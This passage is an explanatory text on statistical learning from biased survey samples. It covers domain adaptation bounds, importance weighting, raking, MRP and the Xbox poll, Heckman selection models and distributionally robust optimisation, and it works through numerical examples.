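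Later versions have the same limitation. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) limits how much the trained model's risk can exceed that of the best rule for the population. The excess is at most a term that shrinks with the number of respondents, plus twice the difference in traits between respondents and the population and twice the difference in outcomes given traits, neither of which shrinks with more data. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the theory to other ways of scoring errors. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ with the smaller of two errors, that of the population's true rule on the respondents and that of the respondents' rule on the population. This still requires knowing how outcomes relate to traits in the population. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a meaningful bound has to include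 both the difference in traits and the difference in outcomes given traits.

### What importance weighting assumes

An analyst who has too few young respondents can count each one more heavily. Importance weighting multiplies each person's loss by w, which is how much commoner their type is in the population than in the sample. If the weights are right, the expected weighted loss of a respondent is exactly the risk under Q:

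$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[w(X)\,L(h(X),Y)\big]=R_Q(h)$$

Mohri writes in *Advanced Machine Learning* that a 2010 paper by Cortes, Mansour and himself analysed this method and proved learning guarantees for it. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* describes bounds by Cortes and colleagues as depending on how stable the weights are. Hoeffding's inequality shows roughly why large weights are a problem. If the largest weight is 20, a person's weighted loss can range from 0 to 20, so the margin for 250,000 respondents is 20 times as wide, at 5.4 points instead of 0.27. The analyst can spot this problem in advance by checking the weights, and the margin still shrinks as the sample grows.

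The equation also holds only with overlap and selection on observed traits. An analyst can partly check overlap by looking for types of people who appear in the census but not in the sample, but has no such check for selection on observed traits because the census doesn't contain the outcome. In the running example, everyone has the same recorded traits, so every weight is 1 and the weighted loss has the same error as the unweighted loss.

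Weights that also depend on the outcome would solve this problem, but the analyst would have to know how selection works. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) proves that with this knowledge, and with samples that together cover the whole population, a model can learn at a rate of the same order as it would from unbiased data. For example, an analyst who knew that holders were twice as likely to answer could count each of the 30 holders as half a person. That leaves 15 holders and 35 others, so holders make up 30%, which is the correct share.

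Laforgue and Clémençon acknowledge that no method can offer statistical guarantees without some understanding of what caused the bias. They add that analysts often have that understanding, for example when they know what sort of person is most likely to answer a questionnaire. But analysts can know that graduates answer more often without knowing whether graduates who hold a particular view answer more often than graduates who don't.

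### Impossibility theorems

These bounds might seem pessimistic only because they describe simple methods. Shai Ben-David, a co-author of the best-known bound, examined that possibility with three colleagues. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked whether any algorithm could do better if it had outcomes for the sample but only traits for the population. They considered three assumptions:

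- The traits have similar distributions in the sample and the population, so the divergence is small.
- Some single rule predicts well in both, so λ is small.
- People with the same traits have the same chance of the outcome in both. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift, and it follows from selection on observed traits.

Earlier work had shown that similar traits and a small λ are together enough for learning to succeed. Covariate shift combined with only one of these conditions is not enough. For either pair of assumptions, and for any algorithm and sample sizes, there is a population that satisfies both assumptions but where the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about at least half of the people.

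The proof uses the same idea as the identification argument. It constructs two populations with identical traits but opposite outcomes, and a sample compatible with both. Any prediction that is right in one population is wrong in the other, so a rule's error rates in the two add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

The last section showed that a flexible model can learn correctly under selection on observed traits, but this requires a sample that includes people with the same traits as those the model will be used on. In one of the constructions, a single trait takes the values 1, 3, 5 and so on in the sample, in tiny units, and everyone there has the outcome "no". In the population the values are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and everyone has the outcome "yes". People with the same trait value always have the same outcome, because no value occurs in both groups. Any rule that splits people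 at a cut-off divides the two groups in almost the same proportions, but the rule that is perfect for the sample is wrong for nearly the whole population.

No real survey looks like this. An analyst can reasonably assume that people with nearly the same traits tend to have similar outcomes, but that is an additional assumption. With a few broad categories, such as six age groups, every category contains many respondents, so exact matches are easy to find. With dozens of detailed traits, hardly anyone in the population has an exact match in the sample, and nobody can test the claim that exact matches have the same outcomes. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of records an algorithm needs can grow without limit as the number of possible trait combinations grows. Most of those records can be population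 records without outcomes, which are usually cheaper to collect.

The impossibility paper also shows that reweighting can do great harm. Suppose respondents are spread evenly along a trait that runs from 0 to 100. Those from 70 to 90 say no, and everyone else says yes. The analyst can only use rules that predict yes below some cut-off and no above it. The best rule for the respondents has its cut-off at 70 and is wrong only for the 10% of them above 90.

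Suppose everyone in the target population is above 90. If they say yes, like the respondents above 90, the unweighted rule is wrong about all of them. With reweighting, the analyst ignores respondents below 90 and moves the cut-off to 100, which gets everyone right. But if people above 90 in the population say no, the unweighted rule is right about everyone and the reweighted rule is wrong about everyone. The analyst has the same data in both cases, including the population's traits.

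### A bound for voter surveys

Stronger assumptions about who answers can produce a much tighter bound. Rome and Kreisel, whose work on customers calling about slow WiFi came up in the last section, suggest that their results also apply to voter surveys. Let Y be 1 for people who support a candidate and 0 for everyone else. They make two assumptions:

- Among non-supporters, the chance of answering doesn't depend on the traits the model receives.
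- Among people with any given traits, supporters are at least as likely to answer as non-supporters.

Under these assumptions, every model and every non-negative loss satisfy

$$R_Q(h)\le\alpha\,R_P(h),\qquad \alpha=\frac{P(S=1)}{P(S=1\mid Y=0)}$$

The factor α is the overall response rate divided by the rate among non-supporters. In the running example, α is 6.5% divided by 5%, or 1.3, so a model that misclassifies 10% of respondents misclassifies at most 13% of the population. In the vaccine example, α is 7.5% divided by 6%, or 1.25. Multiplying the crude model's 40% error rate among respondents by 1.25 gives 50%, which is exactly its error rate in the population.

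The analyst can't calculate α from the sample alone, because it doesn't show how many non-supporters stayed away. But α also equals the share of non-supporters in the population divided by their share among respondents, so the population share is the only outside figure needed. An election result would provide it, but only after the election. Even without that figure, α can't exceed 1 divided by the share of respondents who are non-supporters. When 54% of respondents are non-supporters, the limit is about 1.86, so a 10% error rate among respondents could mean at most 18.6% in the population. Manski's bounds, which need no assumptions, allowed an error rate of up to 94%.

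Rome and Kreisel's second bound compares a model trained on the biased sample with the best possible model for the population. They acknowledge that nobody can compute it in practice, because that requires knowing the best model and the full distribution. It can also be loose. In their simulation with the strongest selection, the bound was a log loss of 1.39, while the trained model's loss was 0.79.

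The assumption about non-supporters is much easier to believe for a call centre than for a survey. Customers whose WiFi works may phone about a bill, which data on their connection wouldn't predict. But education affects who answers surveys, probably among non-supporters as well as supporters.

The bound can fail badly if it does. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people support a candidate, and none of those supporters went to university. Half of the 700 non-supporters are graduates. Supporters answer at a rate of 10%, graduates at 8%, and non-supporters without a degree at 2%. The survey gets 30 supporters, 28 graduates and 7 non-supporters without a degree. The overall response rates for supporters and non-supporters are the same as in the running example, so α is still 1.3.

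Of the 37 non-graduates who answered, 30 support the candidate, so a model trained on this sample predicts that every non-graduate does. It is wrong about 7 of the 65 respondents (11%), and the bound puts its error rate in the population at no more than 14%. The true error rate is 35%, because the population contains 350 non-graduates who don't support the candidate.

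## Reweighting and poststratification

A survey with too few young people can still give a good estimate if the analyst gives each young respondent more weight. Virtually every commercial poll does this, according to Bailey, and a model builder can apply the same weights to the training loss. In poststratification, the analyst first estimates the answer for each type of person, then averages those estimates, weighting each by that type's share of the population. Both corrections need outside information about the population and work only if the survey recorded the traits that affect who answers.

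### Importance weights

The last section gave the formula for importance weighting, and a short derivation shows where its two assumptions come in. Let q(x) be the share of the population with traits x, and p(x) the share of respondents with those traits. Write ℓ_Q(x) for a model's average loss on everyone with traits x, and ℓ_P(x) for its average loss on the respondents among them. The risk under Q is then

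$$R_Q(h)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ell_Q(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\ell_P(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell_P(x)$$

When selection depends only on observed traits, ℓ_P can replace ℓ_Q, and overlap keeps p(x) above zero. The importance weight w(x) is the ratio q(x)/p(x). By Bayes' rule, it equals the overall response rate divided by the response rate of people with traits x, so a group that responds at half the overall rate gets a weight of 2.

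The same weights correct a survey average:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the sample | 20% | 80% |
| Importance weight | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Support for a policy | 60% | 40% |

Weighting raises the estimate of support from 44% to 50%. The weighted estimate is right if the young and old people who answered are typical of their age groups.

Weighting costs some precision. If the sample has 1,000 people, half of the weighted estimate depends on only 200 of them. The usual measure of the loss, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, is an effective sample size:

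$$n_{\text{Kish}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{200\times2.5^2+800\times0.625^2}=640$$

The 95% margin of error is 3.8 points, compared with 3.0 for 1,000 equally weighted answers. Kawano and colleagues point out that Kish's figure accounts only for the uneven weights. It leaves out any selection bias that remains after weighting, which Meng's effective sample size includes.

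Whether weights improve a trained model depends on how flexible the model is. In the earlier example with three age groups, weighting would move the straight line's prediction for young people from 16% to 25%, closer to the true 30%, but it would not improve the model with a separate estimate for each age group. Robbennolt, Pendyala and Bhat, in *Data Collection, Weighting, and Modeling Techniques to Estimate Unbiased Population Parameters*, recommend leaving the weights out when a model is flexible enough in this way, because the unweighted estimates vary less. They argue that, for learning how traits relate to an outcome, covering a wide range of traits matters more than matching the population's mix.

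### Finding the weights

With two or three traits, an analyst can split the population into cells, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree, and weight each respondent by their cell's share of the census divided by its share of the sample. With more traits, many cells have no respondents, and published census tables may not include the size of every cell.

Raking needs only the total for each trait. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones. Suppose the population is 50% young and 40% graduates, and a sample of 100 people has too few young people and too many graduates:

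| Weighted number of | Young graduates | Young non-graduates | Old graduates | Old non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| After matching age | 33.3 | 16.7 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| After matching education | 21.5 | 26.3 | 18.5 | 33.8 |
| After repeating until both match | 22.4 | 27.6 | 17.6 | 32.4 |

Raking preserves the association between the traits in the sample. Young people's odds of being graduates are 1.5 times those of old people both before and after raking. If the two age groups are equally likely to be graduates in the population, young graduates should make up 20% of the total, but they make up 22.4% of the raked sample. Checking the age and education totals won't reveal this error, because both match the population.

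A classifier can take combinations of traits into account. The analyst mixes the respondents with records from the population and trains a model to predict which source each record came from. Each respondent's weight is the predicted probability that the record came from the population, divided by the probability that it came from the sample. If the analyst mixes the 1,000 respondents in the age example with 1,000 census records, the pool contains 500 young people from the census and 200 from the survey, so each young respondent gets a weight of 2.5, the same as before. Kawano and colleagues explain that when the population records come from a survey with unequal chances of selection, the classifier has to include that survey's weights.

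Analysts can also skip the classifier and choose weights directly so that the respondents' averages match the population's. Many sets of weights meet this condition. *Efficient and Robust Transfer Learning of Optimal Individualized Treatment Regimes*, a medical paper, chooses the set closest to equal weights, which limits the loss of precision.

Kernel mean matching extends this to a much longer list of averages. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two people are, and it corresponds to a long, sometimes infinite, list of features φ(x) that nobody has to write down. With n respondents and m population records, the analyst picks the weights that minimise

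$$\left\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\varphi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\varphi(x'_j)\right\|^2$$

while keeping each weight between zero and a cap, and their average close to 1. The expression compares the weighted respondents' average features with the population's. The computer can work it out from the similarity scores alone.

### Extreme weights and large neural networks

Suppose one type of person makes up 10% of the population but only five of 1,000 respondents. Each of the five gets a weight of 20, so if one of them changes their answer, the estimate moves by 2 percentage points. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 355. The weights also become unreliable because calculating them involves dividing by a tiny estimated chance of being in the sample. According to *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes*, a paper on clinical trials,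 weighting can be highly unstable when that chance is close to zero for some people.

Analysts often trim large weights. In this example, capping them at 5 makes the estimate less variable, but the five people then represent less than 3% of the population instead of 10%, so trimming brings back some of the bias.

Weights can have no effect on large neural networks. Doubling a person's weight doubles the penalty for misclassifying them, but this makes little difference to a network that already classifies every training example correctly. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weights affected what networks learned early in training, but that the effect faded as training went on. Penalising large coefficients restored some of the effect. A later paper, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*,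 attributed the problem to the usual loss functions, which shrink exponentially as a network grows more confident. Loss functions that shrink more slowly restored the effect.

This is a limited problem for surveys, because when selection depends on observed traits, such a flexible network doesn't need weights for groups with plenty of respondents. The danger is in groups with few respondents, where the network can memorise five people's answers and learn nothing about others like them, however heavily those answers are weighted.

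### Multilevel regression and the Xbox poll

*Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) tested how far modelling could correct a very skewed opt-in sample. The data came from a poll on the Xbox gaming platform, with 750,148 interviews of 345,858 people over the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Users received no invitation and had to find the poll on the Xbox home page. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate.

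Barack Obama won 52% of the votes cast for the two main candidates. The raw Xbox answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. Wang and colleagues plotted these raw figures day by day without giving an average error. They corrected them with multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP:

1. They divided the electorate into every combination of sex, race, age group, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. This gave 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell.
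2. They fitted a logistic regression for whether a person supported either main candidate, and another for whether those who did supported Obama. Each regression added up an effect for every trait, plus a term for how the person's state had voted in 2008.
3. They used the regressions to predict support in every cell, including cells with no respondents.
4. They averaged the predictions, counting each cell in proportion to its share of the electorate.

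The last step is poststratification. If N_j is the number of voters in cell j and ŷ_j is the predicted support there, the estimate is

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat y_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

To estimate support in one state, or among women, the analyst adds up only the cells that belong to that group.

"Multilevel" describes how the regression handles small groups. It treats the effects of the 51 states as draws from one bell-shaped distribution, estimates how widely they vary, and pulls each state's estimate towards what the rest of the model predicts. As a simplified example, suppose the model predicts 50% support in two states from their other traits, and that states typically differ from such predictions by 5 points. The prediction then carries as much weight as 100 respondents. If 70% of respondents support Obama in both states, the estimate is 54% in a state with 25 respondents and 68%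 in a state with 900. An ordinary average would give 70% in both, although 25 respondents are too few for a reliable estimate.

The census doesn't record party or past vote, so Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. They could therefore have made the estimates during the campaign, though the cell sizes missed four years of change in the electorate. On the day before the election, the errors were:

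| Estimate of Obama's share | Compared with | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| National | Result | 0.6 |
| 50 states and Washington DC | Results | 2.5 on average |
| Groups defined by one trait | 2012 exit poll | 1.5 (median) |
| Groups defined by two traits | 2012 exit poll | 2.4 (median) |

Among women aged 65 and over, the Xbox estimate was 49.5% and the exit poll's was 48.5%. Only about 1% of respondents were that old and 7% were women, so the data may have included just a few hundred older women. The model estimated their support largely by combining an effect of age, learned mostly from men, with an effect of sex, learned mostly from younger people. This gave an accurate estimate here, but it would fail if age affected the outcome differently for men and women. The estimates were less accurate for some large groups, such as white moderates, for whom they were 7 points too high.

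In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues also raked the Xbox answers on age, sex, race, education, party and past vote. This removed the apparent Romney landslide, but the raked figures seemed consistently too favourable to Obama compared with an average of conventional polls. Much of the correction therefore came from these traits and the outside data, not from the multilevel model.

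Party and past vote were particularly useful traits because they predict voting well. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) compared Xbox estimates adjusted for demographic traits with estimates adjusted for party as well. They concluded that much of the movement in the polls came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered, and little from people changing their minds. Adjusting for party is controversial because people can change party as well as candidate. Gelman and colleagues defend it on the grounds that party changes slowly and that they asked about it only once, when each person first took part.

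Mercer (2017), in *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling*, attributes the Xbox poll's result to the conditions the study met. Data on party and past vote made it more plausible that selection depended only on observed traits. The sample was so large that even 1% of it was about 3,400 people, which helped with overlap between the sample and the electorate. Exit polls supplied the electorate's mix of parties, which analysts usually can't get. ASPE estimated vaccine hesitancy in a similar way, but it had no variable that predicted hesitancy as well as past vote predicts present vote. The Xbox poll also covered only one election, and opt-in samples have tended to do best on elections.

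### Combining weights with predictions

Weighting depends on knowing who answers, and poststratification depends on predicting what they say. A doubly robust estimator uses both, and is right if either part is right. It averages a model's predictions m(x) over the population, then adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the n respondents:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{\text{population}}m(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{respondents}}w_i\,\big(y_i-m(x_i)\big)$$

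In the age example, true support is 60% among the young, 40% among the old and 50% overall. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 50% for the young, so its average prediction over the population is 45%. Young respondents' support is 10 points higher than predicted. With correct weights they count for half of the total, so the second term adds 5 points and the estimate is 50%. If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero and the estimate is still 50%. If both are wrong, for instance with the same faulty model and equal weights, the second term adds only 2 points and the estimate is 47%.

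To use any of these methods, the analyst must know the target population's mix of traits when computing the estimate. Someone who trains a model for others to use may not know which population that will be. Multicalibration is meant to prepare a model for many populations at once. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions*, a paper on genetic variants, describes a multicalibrated model as one whose predicted probabilities are accurate overall and within every relevant subgroup.

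Michael Kim and colleagues applied the idea to unknown target populations in *Universal Adaptability*, published in *PNAS* in 2022. The analyst starts with any model and a large collection of groups or weighting functions. An algorithm searches the collection for one on which the model's average error isn't close to zero, shifts the predictions to remove that error, and searches again until it finds none. A short calculation shows why this helps. If the collection includes the importance weights w for some target population, the finished model h satisfies E_P[w(X)(Y − h(X))] = 0, at least approximately, and therefore

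$$\mathbb{E}_Q[Y]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,Y]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,h(X)]=\mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]$$

The model's average prediction is right for that population, even though the model wasn't trained on data from it. In the age example, a model that predicts 44% support for everyone is right on average for the respondents, but 16 points too low for the young and 4 points too high for the old. After the algorithm corrects the predictions for both groups, the model's average prediction is 50% for a population that is half young and 56% for one that is 80% young.

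This guarantee is about averages, so a model can satisfy it and still predict badly for individuals. Multicalibration removes the need to know the target population in advance, but the first equality still requires, as weighting does, that selection depend only on observed traits and that the respondents overlap with the target population on those traits.

### How much bias weighting removes in practice

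In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) tested weighting methods on over 30,000 opt-in interviews from three companies. They drew random subsets of 2,000 to 8,000 people, weighted each in several ways, and compared the results with 24 benchmarks, mostly from federal surveys. One set of weights used age, sex, education, race and region. The other added party, ideology, voter registration and whether the person was an evangelical Christian.

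Besides raking and a classifier, they tested matching, in which the analyst draws 1,500 people from population records, finds the most similar respondent for each, and discards everyone else. No existing dataset contained all the traits they needed, so they built a synthetic population by taking census records and filling in party, ideology and the rest with a statistical model based on other surveys. Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points. Afterwards it was:

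| Average error, in points | Demographic traits only | With political traits added |
|---|---|---|
| Raking, any sample size | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Classifier, 2,000 people | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Classifier, 8,000 people | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Matching, 2,000 people | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Matching, 8,000 people | 7.5 | 6.0 |

The best result removed about 30% of the original error. For these samples, the choice of traits mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding the political traits reduced the error by 1.4 points on average, while no elaborate method beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Combining methods helped slightly, and matching followed by raking brought the error to 6.2 points with only 2,000 people. Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for every survey question.

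Adding the political traits helped most on the questions most closely related to them. For measures of political engagement, such as having voted, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting, 19.4 after demographic weighting and 10.6 once the political traits were added. Errors on questions about family hardly changed, and those on personal finance got slightly worse, so someone training a model to predict income from such a sample can't assume that traits chosen for an election poll will help. The choice of traits also affects estimates of opinion. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46% when Mercer and colleagues added the political traits to raking.

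Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people made almost no difference to the average error. With raking on all the traits, the margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3. Mercer and colleagues attribute this to differences between the respondents and the population on traits the researchers hadn't identified. Some of the remaining error may instead have come from bogus answers, which Pew studied closely only later.

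Google (2019) evaluated its own survey product and found that weighting reduced errors by 10%, compared with 24% for Pew's samples. In a 2013 study cited in Mercer's 2017 slides, 12 of 17 online samples had larger errors after weighting than before.

Sen and Lahiri (2024), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, propose a way to deal with the errors that weighting left in Pew's 2021 opt-in samples. They subtract an estimate of the remaining bias from the weighted opt-in figure, then average the result with a figure from a probability survey that asked the same question. If both figures have a standard error of 1 point, the average has a standard error of 0.7. They prove that this beats an earlier way of combining the two surveys, but the proof treats the bias as known. If the analyst's estimate of the bias is off by 3 points, the combined figure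 is off by 1.5, and its smaller standard error makes the mistake harder to notice.

### When people with the same traits answer differently

Weighting leaves the estimate in the running example at 46%, although only 30% of the population hold the view. Raking, a classifier and kernel mean matching would all give the 65 respondents equal weights, because their recorded traits are identical. A doubly robust estimator would also give 46%, because its model predicts 46% and its errors among the respondents average zero.

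Weighting can even increase this kind of error. Suppose 30% of both young and old people hold the view. Of 1,000 old people, 10% of both holders and others respond, which gives 30 holders among 100 respondents. Of 1,000 young people, 4% of holders and 2% of others respond, which gives 12 holders among 26 respondents. The unweighted estimate is 33%. Weighting by age raises it to 38%, further from the true 30%, because it gives more influence to the 26 young respondents, who are unrepresentative of their age group. Bailey describes the same risk for young working-class men in political polls, where the few who reply may be unusually engaged. This may be one reason some samples get worse after weighting.

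The main attempt to correct for unobserved traits is a selection model published by the economist James Heckman in 1979. It uses one equation for the outcome and another for the decision to answer:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X+\varepsilon,\qquad S=1\ \text{ if }\ \gamma_0+\gamma_1Z+\tau>0$$

Z contains the recorded traits that affect answering, which may include those in X. The terms ε and τ stand for everything unrecorded that affects the outcome and the decision. If trust in the media makes people both readier to answer and more favourable to a politician, ε and τ are correlated. Weighting requires that correlation, r, to be zero, whereas Heckman's method estimates its effect. If ε and τ follow a joint normal distribution, with τ having a standard deviation of 1, the average outcome among respondents is

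$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z,S=1]=\beta_0+\beta_1X+r\,\sigma_\varepsilon\,M,\qquad M=\frac{\phi(\gamma_0+\gamma_1Z)}{\Phi(\gamma_0+\gamma_1Z)}$$

σ_ε is the standard deviation of ε, φ is the normal bell curve, and Φ is the area under it up to a given point, which equals the person's chance of answering. M, the inverse Mills ratio, is 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of answering and 2.1 for someone with a 5% chance. People who answer despite a low predicted chance probably have a strong unrecorded reason, and M measures the strength of that reason. The analyst first models who answered, then calculates M for each respondent and adds it to the regression for Y as an extra trait.

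The method works best with an instrument, something that affects people's chance of answering but not their outcome. Suppose a pollster invites people at random and offers a randomly chosen half of them more money. Of those offered more, 40% reply and rate a politician 52 out of 100 on average, while of those offered less, 10% reply and their average is 56. The two halves started with the same opinions, so, apart from chance, the 4-point gap shows that people who answer more readily like the politician more. M is 0.97 for the larger payment and 1.76 for the smaller one. Extending the line through the two averages to M = 0, where everybody would answer, gives an estimate of 47 for the whole population.

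That figure depends on assuming a normal distribution. If the average rating instead falls in a straight line as the response rate rises, the estimate at a 100% response rate is 44. The survey can't show which assumption is right, because its response rate never exceeded 40%. The instrument shows that there is selection on unobserved traits, and in which direction, but the size of the correction still depends partly on an assumption about people who never answered.

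Without an instrument, the method depends entirely on that assumption. M is then calculated from the same traits that predict the outcome, and is often so close to a linear function of them that the regression can't separate its effect from theirs. Bailey simulated surveys with a 10% response rate and about 1,500 respondents. When a recorded trait had a modest effect on response, Heckman's method without an instrument had a far larger typical error than weighting or ordinary regression, even though the average of its estimates was closer to the truth. With a randomised instrument, it had the smallest typical error, despite using about a quarter fewer answers. When the trait had a strong effect on response, weighting did worst, behind both versions of Heckman's method. The simulated people followed Heckman's two equations, so these results show how the method performs when its assumptions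 hold.

Bailey's own instrument was the choice of topic in his Mechanical Turk experiment. He offered this choice at random, so the offer changed people's chance of choosing the political questions but did not directly affect their opinions.

Heckman's two-step calculation doesn't carry over to yes/no outcomes, which many models are built to predict. Robbennolt and colleagues instead fit two equations together, one for whether a person answers the survey and one for the yes/no outcome. In their simulations, this recovered the true values when they knew how common each combination of traits was in the population, and it improved on existing methods when they knew only the total for each trait. Both approaches are harder to use with an opt-in survey, which has no list of invited people who declined, so the analyst has to use general population records instead.

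## Training for the worst plausible population

Weighting assumes that people with the same recorded traits answer at the same rate, and Heckman's method assumes a particular formula for how they differ. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) needs neither assumption. The analyst chooses a set of populations that could plausibly have produced the sample, then trains the model to minimise its highest loss across them. This limits how badly the model can do, but it doesn't identify the real population, and it can move predictions further from the truth.

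### A minimum over models of a maximum over populations

Ordinary training picks the model with the smallest risk under P. DRO picks the model h that solves

$$\min_h\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal S}\ R_Q(h)$$

where 𝒮 is the set of plausible populations. For each model, the analyst finds the population in 𝒮 where its risk is highest, and then chooses the model for which that highest risk is lowest. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of people in one plausible population and 40% in another, while a second model is wrong about 20% and 25%. DRO picks the second, even if the analyst thinks the first population is much more likely.

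If 𝒮 contains the real population, the model's risk on that population can't exceed its worst-case risk over 𝒮. This guarantee doesn't hold if 𝒮 leaves out the real population, and it's of little use if 𝒮 is so wide that every model has a very high worst-case risk.

𝒮 is usually a ball around the training distribution P, containing every joint distribution of X and Y within some distance of P. One family of distances, the f-divergences, depends on how much more or less common each kind of record becomes, so the populations in the ball are reweighted versions of the respondents. *Contextures* (2025) describes a simple method of this type, in which the analyst minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss on the worst-off fraction of the data, such as the worst fifth. The Wasserstein distance measures how far records would have to move to turn one distribution into another,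 for example how much people's incomes would have to change. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include values that no respondent reported.

Analysts can also name groups in advance. In group DRO, they minimise the highest average loss of any group:

$$\min_h\ \max_g\ R_g(h)$$

Group DRO covers every possible mix of the groups because, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. It still assumes that the respondents in each group are typical of that group. A model that does well on young respondents may do badly on young people who never respond.

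The group with the highest loss isn't always the one the survey missed. In the earlier example with three age groups, the straight line fitted to the respondents predicted 16% support among the young, whose true support was 30%, and 57% among the old, whose true support was 60%. But the average squared error was higher for the old (0.241) than for the young (0.230), because a 60–40 split is harder to predict than a 30–70 split. Group DRO would fit the old exactly. After that it couldn't reduce the worst loss further, so it would accept a line that predicted only 14% for the young.

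### Limiting only the selection that nobody can see

A ball around the joint distribution covers differences in both traits and outcomes. Survey analysts can usually measure the differences in traits. For instance, people with at most a high school education were 39% of US adults but 14% of the Household Pulse's unweighted respondents, so they were 2.8 times as common in the population as in the sample. A ball wide enough to include a change that large would also include populations in which outcomes were 2.8 times as common among people with the same traits.

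*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) restricts the set of populations to those that differ from the sample only in their mix of traits. In one test, models trained on 1,500 red wines predicted the quality of white wines, and this method did better than both ordinary training and DRO that allows for joint shifts in traits and outcomes. But like weighting, it doesn't account for selection on unobserved traits.

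Sahoo and colleagues do the reverse. They let observed traits affect who answers to any degree and limit the rest with a selection bound, Γ:

$$\frac1\Gamma\ \le\ \frac{P(S=1\mid X=x,\,Y=y)}{P(S=1\mid X=x)}\ \le\ \Gamma$$

The fraction compares the response rate of people with traits x and outcome y with the response rate of everyone with traits x. When Γ is 1, the two rates are equal, so selection depends only on observed traits. When Γ is 2, people with a given outcome can answer at between half and twice the rate of everyone with the same traits. Γ doesn't limit differences between people with different traits, so if education is an observed trait, graduates could still answer ten times as often as non-graduates.

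By Bayes' rule, the same limits apply to how common each outcome is. If people with an outcome answer at twice the usual rate, that outcome is half as common in the population as among respondents with the same traits. The plausible populations are therefore those in which every outcome is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common as among these respondents.

### Deriving the robust loss

Take a model and one type of person, and rank the respondents of that type by the model's loss on them. To build the worst plausible population, make the people with the largest losses Γ times as common as they are in the sample, and everyone else 1/Γ times as common. If t is the share of respondents who get the larger weight, the new shares must still add up to 1:

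$$\Gamma t+\frac{1-t}{\Gamma}=1\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t=\frac{1}{\Gamma+1}$$

When Γ is 2, the third of respondents with the largest losses get a weight of 2, and the other two-thirds get a weight of ½. The weighted shares add up to ⅔ + ⅓ = 1, as required.

The risk in this worst population is a mixture of two averages:

$$\frac1\Gamma\times(\text{average loss})+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\times(\text{average of the largest }\tfrac{1}{\Gamma+1}\text{ of losses})$$

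The second average is a conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose three respondents have losses of 1, 2 and 6, and Γ is 2. The average loss is 3, and the largest third of the losses averages 6. When Γ is 2 the two averages have equal weight, so the worst-case risk is 4.5.

This is awkward to minimise directly, because the ranking changes whenever the model does. Sahoo and colleagues solve the problem with a result that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000, which turns a CVaR into a minimum over a threshold a. The new loss for each respondent is

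$$L_{RU}=\frac1\Gamma\,L+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)a+\Big(\Gamma-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\max(L-a,\,0)$$

Here L is the ordinary loss. In the example with three respondents, the average of the new loss is 5 when a is 1 or 7, and 4.5 when a is anywhere from 2 to 6. The minimum of this average, 4.5, is the worst-case risk, and the analyst can find it without ranking the respondents.

The right threshold depends on the type of person, so the analyst trains two functions together: h(x), which makes the prediction, and α(x), which gives the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues call this Rockafellar–Uryasev (RU) regression and use a neural network for each function. If the original loss is convex in the prediction, the new loss is convex in the prediction and threshold together, so any local minimum is also a global one. Training the neural networks can still end at a worse local minimum, because a network's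 output isn't a linear function of its coefficients.

If the model h is flexible enough to treat each type of person separately, the solution doesn't depend on how common each type is, so the analyst doesn't need to know the target population's mix of traits. Everyone in that population must still resemble somebody in the sample. A straight line isn't that flexible, so the analyst has to multiply its loss by importance weights. Even with these weights, the threshold function must be flexible.

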